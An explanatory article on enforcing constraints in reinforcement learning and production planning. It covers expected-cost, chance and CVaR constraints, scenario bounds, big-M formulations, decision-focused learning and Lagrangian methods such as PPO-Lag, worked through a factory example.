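# Enforcing safety constraints on learned policies in reinforcement learning and production planning

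## What does it mean to put a constraint on a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Ordinary training does not forbid any action, so if violating a constraint increases the reward, the program learns to violate it more often.

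Safe reinforcement learning is the field that tries to limit what such policies do. Production planners face a related problem, because they have to commit to quantities before they know the demand. Methods from the two fields enforce a limit by penalising violations during training, blocking unsafe actions, correcting an action before it takes effect, or computing each action by solving an optimisation problem that contains the limit. What any of these methods can guarantee depends first on the form of the limit, and limits with similar wording can have quite different forms.

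### A factory as a decision process

A factory that decides every hour how many units to make can be described as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. In this model, the state is whatever matters for what happens next, such as stock, open orders and machine temperature. The action is the quantity to produce, and the reward is the hour's profit. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, since nobody knows which orders will arrive. The probabilities that govern this step are the system's dynamics. An episode is a run of fixed length, here 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

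A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, which the model keeps apart from the reward. Suppose the factory incurs a cost of 1 for every hour in which it draws more power than its grid contract allows, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,k.$$

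Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action in hour $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c_i$ is the $i$-th cost, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all episodes the policy could produce. A person chooses the limits $d_i$. The factory's numbers follow those in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran simulated robots for 1,000 steps per episode, assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and set the limit at 25.

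Many versions of the formula also discount, multiplying each later term by a further factor slightly below 1. This is often harmless for profits but can matter a good deal for safety costs. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, an overload 500 hours into the episode counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

### Four forms of constraint

The limit in the CMDP formula is an expected-cost constraint. It restricts the average cost over many episodes, so single episodes may exceed it. This is the most convenient form of constraint to work with. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that the cost has the same additive structure as the reward, so the same methods can estimate both.

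Every action or state must satisfy a hard constraint. For example, the factory cannot use more of an ingredient than it has in store. A hard limit can also apply to a running total, and Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into an hourly one. The factory starts the episode with a budget of 25 overload hours, subtracts each overload, and includes the remainder in the state. Once the remainder is zero, only actions that cause no overload are admissible. The method works in theory for any non-negative cost, but the factory still needs to have an admissible action available when the budget runs out.

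A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation, for instance by requiring that the factory have at most a 5% chance of overloading the grid at least once in an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this probability as the average of a single yes-or-no variable for the whole episode, in place of the sum over hours in the CMDP formula. They note that a limit on a suitably chosen cumulative cost can imply the probability limit, but that the two limits are not equivalent.

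The last form restricts the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost over the worst outcomes, say the worst 5% of episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an example close to the factory's, in which a CVaR limit on stockout penalties controls losses during rare demand spikes that a limit on average stockouts can miss. Some authors use α for the share of bad cases averaged over (5%), and others use it for the share left out (95%).

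Two example policies show how much the forms of constraint differ. A steady policy overloads the grid for 25 hours in every episode. An erratic policy never overloads it in 97.5% of episodes but overloads it for all 1,000 hours in the remaining 2.5%. Both have an expected cost of 25 overloaded hours per episode.

| Constraint | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: no overload, ever | fails | fails |
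| Expected cost at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| Chance: cost above 25 in at most 1% of episodes | 0%, passes | 2.5%, fails |
| Chance: any overload in at most 5% of episodes | 100%, fails | 2.5%, passes |
| CVaR: mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | 25, passes | 500, fails |

The two chance constraints rank the policies in opposite orders, and either ranking can be right, depending on the harm overloads do. If overloads wear out a transformer slowly, 25 hours are tolerable and 1,000 are a disaster, so the steady policy is safer. If a single overload trips the local grid, the steady policy causes a blackout in every episode and the erratic one in one episode out of forty. An expected-cost limit does not distinguish between these situations. According to Wachi and colleagues, stricter constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually bring more safety but less reward.

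### A threshold per action is not a threshold per episode

A second ambiguity in chance constraints is the unit that the probability refers to. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which claims to put probabilistic constraints on any AI model, applies the threshold to each individual action. In its production example, the unknown state is demand, the program receives past demand data, and the action is the production decision. The probability that this decision violates a constraint must not exceed a threshold that the user picks.

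Suppose the user picks 0.0001, one violation in 10,000 decisions. If violations in different hours are independent, the probability of at least one violation in an episode is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. Over a year of hourly decisions it is about 58%. A threshold that looks very strict for one decision is rather loose for a plant that never stops deciding.

Assuming independence is convenient but often wrong, because a single heatwave or faulty sensor can cause violations for many hours in a row. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. For the factory, this limits the risk per episode to at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. The true risk could be far lower. If the violations were concentrated in a few episodes, with every hour of those episodes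 in violation, the risk per episode would be only 0.01%.

Boole's inequality also gives a recipe for the opposite direction. To keep the risk per episode below 1%, it is enough to keep the risk per action below 0.00001. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of substitution a conservative approximation, because it rules out some policies that would in fact have met the original limit. They add that limits on whole episodes are hard to handle directly, and that most work therefore relies on approximations or extra assumptions. (Production planners have their own ways of solving chance constraints, mostly for decisions over a few periods.)

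### Why a penalty is not a limit

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation is an alternative to a constraint, but it doesn't directly limit the number of violations. Suppose an overload earns the factory an extra $300 in any hour. With a penalty of $200, the best policy overloads the grid in all 1,000 hours, and with a penalty of $400, it never does. No penalty in between reliably produces 25 overloads. If the gain varies from hour to hour, some penalty will usually come close to 25, but its size depends on how often the most profitable hours occur, and so on dynamics the program has yet to learn. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer has no way to convert a safety requirement into the right penalty and check it before training. If the penalty is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing useful.

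OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the Safety Gym benchmark illustrates constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine, which is a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

Sometimes no fixed penalty works even in principle. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is for the agent to choose between its two moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the time.

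Suppose we try to obtain this policy with a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step in each region. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the best policy eventually stops visiting the other. If both regions have the same reward and it is less than the base's, the agent returns to the base after every visit and spends half its time there, so at least one region gets at most a quarter of its time. If both have the same reward and it is more than the base's, the agent settles in one region and never leaves. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, so the reward doesn't favor the right one. This small example has a common structure, in which one agent must fulfil several minimum shares. A factory that has to split its time between two product lines faces a similar problem.

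In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) simulated insulin treatment for a person with type 1 diabetes. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common than under the initial policy, even though the reward penalised dangerously low blood sugar. Their own algorithm, which changed the treatment only when a statistical test supported the change, never proposed such a policy in those trials.

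### Violations during training and violations in use

A policy that satisfies its constraint when released may have violated it thousands of times during training. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "safe execution" when the finished policy satisfies the constraint and "safe learning" when every policy tried during training does, and an algorithm can achieve either without the other.

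Ray and colleagues measure safety during training with the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a training run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even such a run could contain 250,000 unsafe steps. The measure has weaknesses, some of which they concede. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe phases can have the same cost rate as a stable one, and a long run can have a low cost rate despite a very unsafe start.

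At one decision an hour, the factory would take more than 1,100 years to make 10 million decisions. The program would have to train in a simulator, where overloads hurt nobody, and the policy would then depend on how closely the simulator resembles the plant. Another option is offline learning, in which the program learns from existing records and does not touch the plant until the policy is finished. Neither method guarantees anything about constraint violations once the policy is in use.

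When a policy must be trained on the real system, it matters whether the initial policy is safe. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound for a method that updates a policy step by step. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a small margin of the limit. If it is unsafe, the excess over the limit shrinks towards that margin. The margin depends on how many trial runs the method uses per update and how biased its estimates are. The probability that the bound holds falls with the number of updates, just as risks per action add up over an episode. If each update may fail with probability 0.0001, the bound is guaranteed to hold over 1,000 updates with a probability of only 90%. Mestres and colleagues also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, and acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold in those experiments.

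### What a method has to know or assume

Somebody has to supply the constraint. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, for which the program has to learn a checking function. The limit set by the factory's ingredient stock is explicit. "Do not make products that nobody will buy" is implicit because it depends on future demand. Either kind can be wrong. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that its method keeps outputs inside a specified set, but warns that the proof does not show that the set captures what people mean by safety. In some of its preliminary experiments, the formal guarantee held but the intended property failed.

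To prevent violations rather than count them afterwards, a method also needs some knowledge of the dynamics. Whether the furnace can safely run at full power this hour depends on how hot it will be in the next hour. Methods that block unsafe actions get this knowledge from a model of the environment. *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its review of safe learning that their guarantees are only as reliable as the model.

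Labelled data can replace part of that knowledge. Kim and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a constraint will hold, then measure its errors on examples with known safety labels. Very small thresholds require many labelled examples. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a violation probability is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent examples, all without violations.

A method needs a fallback for when the data are insufficient. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies to language models, returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot confirm that a candidate is safe. In a factory, going an hour without a decision also has consequences, so the factory needs a default action, such as last week's production plan or an idle line. Someone must establish beforehand that the default is safe in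 the state in which the factory will need it. This is probably easy for a bakery, but for a furnace that cracks when it cools too quickly, switching off may be the most dangerous option.

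## How do production planners enforce constraints under uncertain demand?

Production planners usually use mathematical programming, in which they write their limits into an optimisation problem and a program called a solver searches for the best plan. The solver accepts only plans that satisfy the limits, whereas a policy trained with penalties learns to respect them, more or less, by being penalised for breaking them.

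### What a solver guarantees

A mathematical program consists of decision variables, which are the quantities to choose, an objective such as profit, and constraints. Suppose the factory makes two products. A unit of product A earns $30 and takes two machine hours, a unit of product B earns $20 and takes one, and each needs 1 kg of the same material. This week the factory has 100 machine hours and 80 kg of material, and starting the line for product A costs $300. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the quantities and $y$ is 1 when the line is on and 0 when it is off, the program is

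$$\max\ 30x_A+20x_B-300y\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2x_A+x_B\le 100,\quad x_A+x_B\le 80,\quad x_A\le 50y,$$

with $x_A,x_B\ge 0$ and $y\in\{0,1\}$. The constraint $x_A\le 50y$ stops the factory from making product A with the line off. When the line is on, the constraint has no effect, because the machine hours already limit product A to 50 units.

Solvers handle on/off choices by branch and bound. The solver first lets $y$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The best solution uses 0.4 of a start-up and earns $1,680, so no real plan can earn more. The solver then tries both settings of $y$. With the line off, the factory makes 80 units of B and earns $1,600. With the line on, it makes 20 units of A and 60 of B and earns $1,500, so the line stays off. A plant with hundreds of on/off choices has too many combinations to try individually,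 but the solver can discard a group of combinations once the group's upper bound falls below the profit of a plan it has already found.

The search ends with the best plan or with a proof that no plan meets every constraint, for instance if the factory also owes its customers 90 units. On large problems, the solver may reach a time limit first and return the best plan found so far, or none. Any plan it returns satisfies every constraint in the program, within tiny numerical tolerances. But some constraints depend on next week's demand, which the planner doesn't know.

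### Chance constraints

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) explained that a chance constraint can sometimes be replaced with an ordinary one that contains no random quantity.

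For example, suppose that demand $D$ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and that the planner accepts a shortage risk of at most 5%. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations with probability 5%, so for a stock of $x$ units

$$P(D>x)\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\ge 100+1.645\times 20\approx 133.$$

The solver then only has to handle the constraint $x\ge 133$. This bound is as low as it is largely because demand is assumed to be normal. If the planner knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, Cantelli's inequality gives a safe stock of about 187.

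With four products, the planner may want at most a 5% risk that any of them runs out. Stocking 133 units of each is not enough. If the demands are independent, the probability of at least one shortage is $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the joint risk cannot exceed 5% if each product gets a quarter of the permitted risk, 1.25%. This requires a stock 2.24 standard deviations above mean demand, or about 145 units of each product.

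When demands are independent, the union bound adds almost no excess stock, since the exact calculation also gives about 145 units of each product. The excess is larger when demands move together. If all four products always sold in equal numbers, 133 units of each would be enough, and the bound would add 48 unnecessary units in total. Splitting the risk unequally is sometimes cheaper. If one product costs ten times as much to store as the others, allowing it a 3.5% risk and the others 0.5% each cuts the total storage cost by 3.5%.

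*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) works with the joint probability directly and, under certain restrictions, turns the problem into a deterministic nonlinear program. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) describes chance-constrained problems in general as extremely difficult to solve exactly. One reason is that the acceptable plans may not form a convex set, so a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable.

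### Robust plans and sampled scenarios

In robust optimisation, the planner specifies a set of possible cases instead of probabilities, and the solver searches for the best plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the set contains every demand between 40 and 160, the factory stocks 160 units of each product. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the planner has to cut the set off somewhere, and the guarantee doesn't cover demand above that cutoff.

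Covering rare cases can be very expensive. Calafiore and Campi construct an example in which the cost must be at least 1,000,000 in one case out of a million and can be 0 in all the others. The robust solution, which covers every case, costs 1,000,000, while a chance constraint that allows any risk above one in a million reduces the cost to 0. Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on the consequences of violating the constraint in the rare case, which the example does not specify.

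The scenario approach replaces the probability with a sample. The planner draws $N$ demand scenarios from records or a simulator, and the solver finds the best plan that works in all of them. How many scenarios does it take for the plan to work in nearly all the cases the planner did not draw? The answer depends on the permitted risk ε that the plan fails in a new case, and on the probability β of drawing a sample so unlucky that the plan's risk exceeds ε. For convex problems with $n$ decision variables, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives the sufficient number

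$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+n\right).$$

With four stock levels, a risk of 5% and β equal to one in a million, the bound is (2/0.05)(ln(1,000,000) + 4), or about 713 scenarios. The bound holds for any demand distribution if the scenarios are drawn independently from it.

An early bound by Calafiore and Campi, $N\ge n/(\varepsilon\beta)-1$, would have required 80 million scenarios. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later proved that the probability of an unlucky sample is at most

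$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

and that some convex problems reach this value exactly, so no general bound can improve on it. For the four products, it reduces the number of scenarios to 418.

The number of decision variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can determine the best plan in a convex problem. Campi and Garatti call a scenario a support constraint if removing it would change the plan, and a problem with $n$ variables has at most $n$ of them. In the stock example, the solver sets each stock level to the highest demand in the sample for that product, so at most four of the 418 scenarios determine the plan. The remaining scenarios, at least 414 of them, act much like a test that the plan has passed.

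A factory that doesn't know the demand distribution holds more stock than it needs. If demand is normal, a plan based on 418 scenarios holds an average of about 160 units of each product, where 145 would have been enough, and the average risk of a shortage is below 1%, although 5% is permitted. With 10,000 scenarios, the average stock rises to about 177 units. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) calls such plans overly conservative, since their true risk falls towards zero as the sample grows.

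Making β tiny adds few scenarios because β enters the formula through a logarithm, but making ε tiny adds many. For a risk of 0.0001 per decision, the simple bound requires about 356,000 scenarios, or 40 years of hourly records, and consecutive hours are hardly independent.

On/off choices are not convex, so these bounds do not cover them. *On sample average approximation for two-stage stochastic programs without relatively complete recourse* (2019) gives a bound for a finite list of possible plans, where the number of scenarios required grows with the logarithm of the number of unacceptable plans. For 20 on/off choices, which allow about a million plans, 554 scenarios suffice at the same risk and confidence. Plants usually mix on/off choices with continuous quantities. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) extends the scenario approach to some non-convex problems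 and applies it to scheduling power plants.

### Switching constraints off with big-M

A scenario plan has to cope with every case in the sample, including the freak ones. Sometimes a planner would rather let the solver ignore a few. Suppose the factory has 1,000 scenarios and may fail in 50 of them. Each scenario $i$ gets an on/off variable $z_i$, and the program contains the constraints

$$x_j+Mz_i\ge d_{ij}\ \text{ for every product } j \text{ and scenario } i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{1000} z_i\le 50,$$

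where $x_j$ is the stock of product $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the demand for it in scenario $i$, and $M$ is a large number. If $z_i$ is 0, the stock must cover the demand. If $z_i$ is 1, the left side is so large that the constraint always holds, which amounts to switching it off. Textbooks call this the big-M device. The start-up constraint for product A uses it too, with 50 as $M$.

If $M$ is too small, a constraint stays partly in force after the solver has switched it off, and the program excludes good plans. If $M$ is too large, the upper bounds in the search become weak and the solver slows down. A large $M$ can also allow rounding to break the constraint. Solvers typically accept a value like 0.000001 as zero, so with $M$ at a billion, a shortage of 1,000 units can go undetected.

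A plan that fails in 5% of 1,000 sampled scenarios can have a true risk above 5%, because the solver chooses to leave uncovered the 50 scenarios that are most expensive to cover. Even with a single product, the true risk is above 5% about half the time. Calafiore and Campi recommend testing a finished plan on fresh samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 fresh samples are enough to estimate the plan's risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

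### Why a good forecast can give a bad plan

So far demand has had one fixed distribution. A real factory also has data that help predict next week's demand, such as the season and recent orders. In predict-then-optimise, a machine learning model forecasts the unknown numbers, and the solver uses the forecast as if it were certain.

An accurate forecast can still produce a bad plan. If a model correctly predicts a mean demand of 100 units and the factory stocks 100, the factory will run short about half the time. Training for accuracy usually penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but in production an underestimate may lose a customer, while an overestimate may only leave extra stock.

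*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such plans fail. In one problem, a brass factory needs at least 627.54 units of copper and 369.72 units of zinc. It buys ore from ten suppliers at the lowest cost, but has to predict how much metal each ore contains. When a neural network trained for accuracy made the predictions, 53% of the purchases contained too little of at least one metal. In two knapsack problems, where the task is to pack the most valuable items within capacity limits, the failure rates were 33% and 60%.

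Cost minimisation probably explains much of this. The cheapest plan buys just enough metal according to the forecast, so even a small error in the wrong direction makes it infeasible. The solver also tends to choose suppliers whose ore is forecast to be richer than it is. Mandi and colleagues therefore train the model with one penalty for forecasts that lead to infeasible plans and another for forecasts that rule out the optimal plan. With a weight of 0.8 on the first penalty, failures fell to 6% and 4% in the knapsack problems and 18% for brass, but the feasible plans were further from optimal. With all the weight on feasibility, the model could learn to pack nothing, which never exceeds a capacity limit.

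### Training a forecast through the solver

Another remedy is to train the forecasting model on the cost of the resulting plan. Neural networks learn from derivatives, so this requires the derivative of the plan with respect to the forecast. For example, a planner might match production to the forecast as closely as possible in a factory that can make at most 120 units. If the forecast is 100, raising it by one unit raises the plan by one unit, so the derivative is 1. If the forecast is 130, a small change in it leaves the plan at 120, so the derivative is 0.

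Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, generalise this to quadratic programs, which minimise $\tfrac12 z^\top Qz+q^\top z$ subject to $Az=b$ and $Gz\le h$. At the best solution $z^*$, the following conditions hold:

$$Qz^*+q+A^\top\nu^*+G^\top\lambda^*=0,\qquad Az^*=b,\qquad \lambda_i^*(Gz^*-h)_i=0.$$

Here $\nu^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are Lagrange multipliers, and the last condition makes an inequality's multiplier zero unless $z^*$ lies exactly at that inequality's limit. Differentiating the conditions gives a system of linear equations for the change in $z^*$. Their solver already does most of the computation needed to solve this system when it finds $z^*$, so the derivative takes very little extra computation. The quadratic program can then serve as a layer inside a neural network.

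*Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) used such derivatives to schedule electricity generation for the next 24 hours, with more than eight years of grid data. A shortage cost 100 times as much as an equal surplus, and output could change only by a limited amount from hour to hour. A network trained for accuracy made the best forecasts, but a network trained to reduce the schedule's cost produced schedules that cost 38.6% less. The reduction was only 8.6% when compared with a forecaster that gave more weight to costly errors. In a battery storage task, the gains were not statistically significant.

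The solver met the hour-to-hour limit in every schedule, because that limit does not depend on the forecast. Donti and colleagues also tried a network that chose the schedule directly, without a solver, and it could not learn the limit well enough. The solver does not guarantee that constraints involving demand will be met, and Donti and colleagues suggest turning those constraints into penalties. They leave sequences of decisions, as in reinforcement learning, to future work.

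With on/off choices, the derivative is no longer useful. In the two-product factory, the plan stays exactly the same as the profit on product A rises from $30 to just under $35 per unit, and above $35 it jumps from 0 to 20 units. The derivative is zero on either side of the jump, so training gets no signal. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, get around this with one extra call to the solver. If $w$ are the predicted costs, $y(w)$ is the resulting plan and $L$ is the training loss, they use

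$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[y(w)-y(w')\right],\qquad w'=w+\lambda\frac{dL}{dy},$$

as the derivative of the loss with respect to the costs. The number $\lambda$ is a step size here, not a multiplier. A larger step is more likely to cross a jump and give a useful signal, but it follows the original problem less closely. The method applies to predicted costs in a linear objective, so the constraints stay fixed and every plan still satisfies them.

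Some recent work builds constraints into the network instead. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable layer whose output provably satisfies a set of linear inequalities for every input. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by correcting the output step by step. Under certain regularity conditions, it can make the remaining violation as small as the user likes. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) moves outputs towards sets defined by mixed-integer linear constraints, which can include on/off choices. All three methods need the constraint as a formula.

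### When the constraint itself is learned

Some constraints have no usable formula. For example, planners may need a long simulation to find out whether a reactor will produce enough benzene, so they train a model to approximate the simulation and give the model to the solver as a constraint. Because the model makes errors, planners commonly add a safety margin using conformal prediction. They measure the model's errors on held-out examples and choose a margin that covers, say, 90% of them.

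*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) puts such margins into a mixed-integer program and proves a guarantee for the resulting plan. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that the proof assumes that, among truly feasible plans and likewise among infeasible ones, the margin is equally likely to cover the error whether or not the program accepts the plan. This is hard to believe because solvers tend to find plans for which the learned constraint is too lenient.

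Thind and colleagues tested a constant margin on simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. It covered 89% to 94% of random inputs, as intended, but barely reduced the share of the solver's decisions that violated the true constraint: from 49% to 48% for the reactor, 37% to 35% for the plant and 51% to 48% for the network. In another experiment on the reactor and the plant, with several kinds of model and margin, coverage of the solver's decisions fell as low as 17%. Coverage was higher for random inputs equally close to the boundary in almost every run, so the solver's selection was a large part of the problem. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 99% fixed the problem for one type of model but made solutions 20% to 26% worse, and it did not fully fix the problem for a neural network. The framework of Kim and colleagues also passes a learned safety check to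 an optimisation step, so it could have the same problem.

As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose testing the margin on decisions that the solver actually returns. They fix a margin, solve 300 new problems with it, and check each answer against the true simulation. For a target risk of 12%, they certify the margin if at most 19 answers violate the constraint. This threshold is strict enough to account for the 40 margins they tested. On fresh problems, none of the 22 certified margins they checked had a violation rate above 5%, and all eight rejected margins they checked had rates above 12%.

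Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulations, which is a lot if each one takes an hour. The certificate also covers only one solver and one distribution of objectives. If prices shift or the factory changes its solver settings, the solver may return different plans, so the factory has to run the test again.

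## How does a Lagrange multiplier make a policy respect a limit?

A solver can reject a plan that breaks a constraint because it has the constraint as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the expected cost of a policy usually has no known formula, so the training program can only run the policy, count the violations and change the policy a little. Lagrangian methods suit this kind of training because they need only an estimate of the average cost. They apply a penalty to each unit of cost and adjust the penalty until the average meets the limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes them as the dominant approach to safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment.

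### From a limit to a price

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty a policy receives for each unit of cost above the limit, and also the bonus it receives for each unit below.

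Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make the Lagrangian as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above the limit, the opponent can push the Lagrangian towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit.

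Lagrangian methods reverse the order and look for the price at which the best policy's Lagrangian is smallest. This makes the problem much easier, because for a fixed price the term λd is a constant and the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The program then alternates between two updates:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\bigl[J_r(\pi_{\theta_k})-\lambda_k J_c(\pi_{\theta_k})\bigr],\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta_\lambda\,(J_c(\pi_{\theta_{k+1}})-d)\bigr).$$

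Here θ is the policy network's weights, and the two η are step sizes. The update on the left improves the policy using the current multiplier. The update on the right raises the multiplier if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy is below the limit. With several limits, each has its own multiplier. In the factory where an overload earns an extra $300, the multiplier would rise from zero towards $300 per overload.

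### PPO-Lag

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. PPO-Lag adds a multiplier to it. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode and update λ.
3. For each recorded action, estimate the reward advantage $A^r$ and the cost advantage $A^c$, which are the extra reward and extra cost the action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state.
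4. Combine the two into $A=A^r-\lambda A^c$.
5. Change the network's weights to make actions with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the clipped form of step 5, in which the program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε at 0.2, making a good action more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, so the policy has no reason to move further in that round.

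In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise make the updates very large. They also estimate future rewards and future costs with separate networks, because a single network trained on the combined reward would be out of date whenever λ changed.

The same technique works with other algorithms. SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag choose actions that maximise estimated future reward minus λ times estimated future cost (*SGPC*, 2026). They learn from stored experience, so they need fewer trial runs. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* reports that such methods have biased value estimates, while PPO-Lag is more stable but needs more trial runs.

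### An example with one state

Suppose each episode consists of a single decision. Action A has reward 10 and cost 1, action B has reward 4 and cost 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.2. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4+6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best policy within the limit therefore picks A 20% of the time and has an expected reward of 5.2.

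The Lagrangian is

$$4+6p-\lambda(p-0.2)=4+0.2\lambda+(6-\lambda)\,p.$$

The best response is always A when λ is below 6 and always B when λ is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of $p$ is equally good because the penalty cancels A's extra reward. This value of λ is also the rate at which relaxing the limit raises the best reward, so relaxing it from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.6.

Suppose the program finds the best policy for each value of λ before updating λ with a step size of 0.1. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.08 per update while the policy always picks A, so λ takes about 75 updates to reach 6, and the policy's cost is five times the limit throughout. After that, each round with A raises λ by 0.08 and each round with B lowers it by 0.02, so the program settles into about one round of A for every four of B.

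Averaged over these later rounds, the cost is 0.2 and the reward is 5.2, exactly as intended. But no single policy has these values. Each one either breaks the limit or earns a reward of only 4, so a user who keeps only the last policy will have one of these two problems. Keeping all the later policies and drawing one at random for each episode would solve this here, but storing hundreds of large networks is rarely convenient.

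*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an upper bound on the multiplier using any policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The bound is the reward that this policy gives up compared with the optimum, divided by its margin below the limit. Always picking B gives up 1.2 and has a margin of 0.2, so the bound is 6, which is the multiplier's exact value in this case. If no policy can meet the limit, there is no such bound. The measured cost is then always too high, and the multiplier keeps rising for as long as training continues.

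### What a zero duality gap leaves out

Reversing the order of the two choices is safe only if both orders give the same value. For any nonnegative multiplier λ, the maximum Lagrangian over all policies is at least the best reward within the limit, because the multiplier term never lowers the Lagrangian of a policy within the limit below its reward. The duality gap is the difference between these two values at the multiplier that minimizes it. In the example, the maximum Lagrangian is 10 − 0.8λ for λ below 6 and 4 + 0.2λ for λ above 6. Its minimum is 5.2, which equals the best reward within the limit, so the gap is zero.

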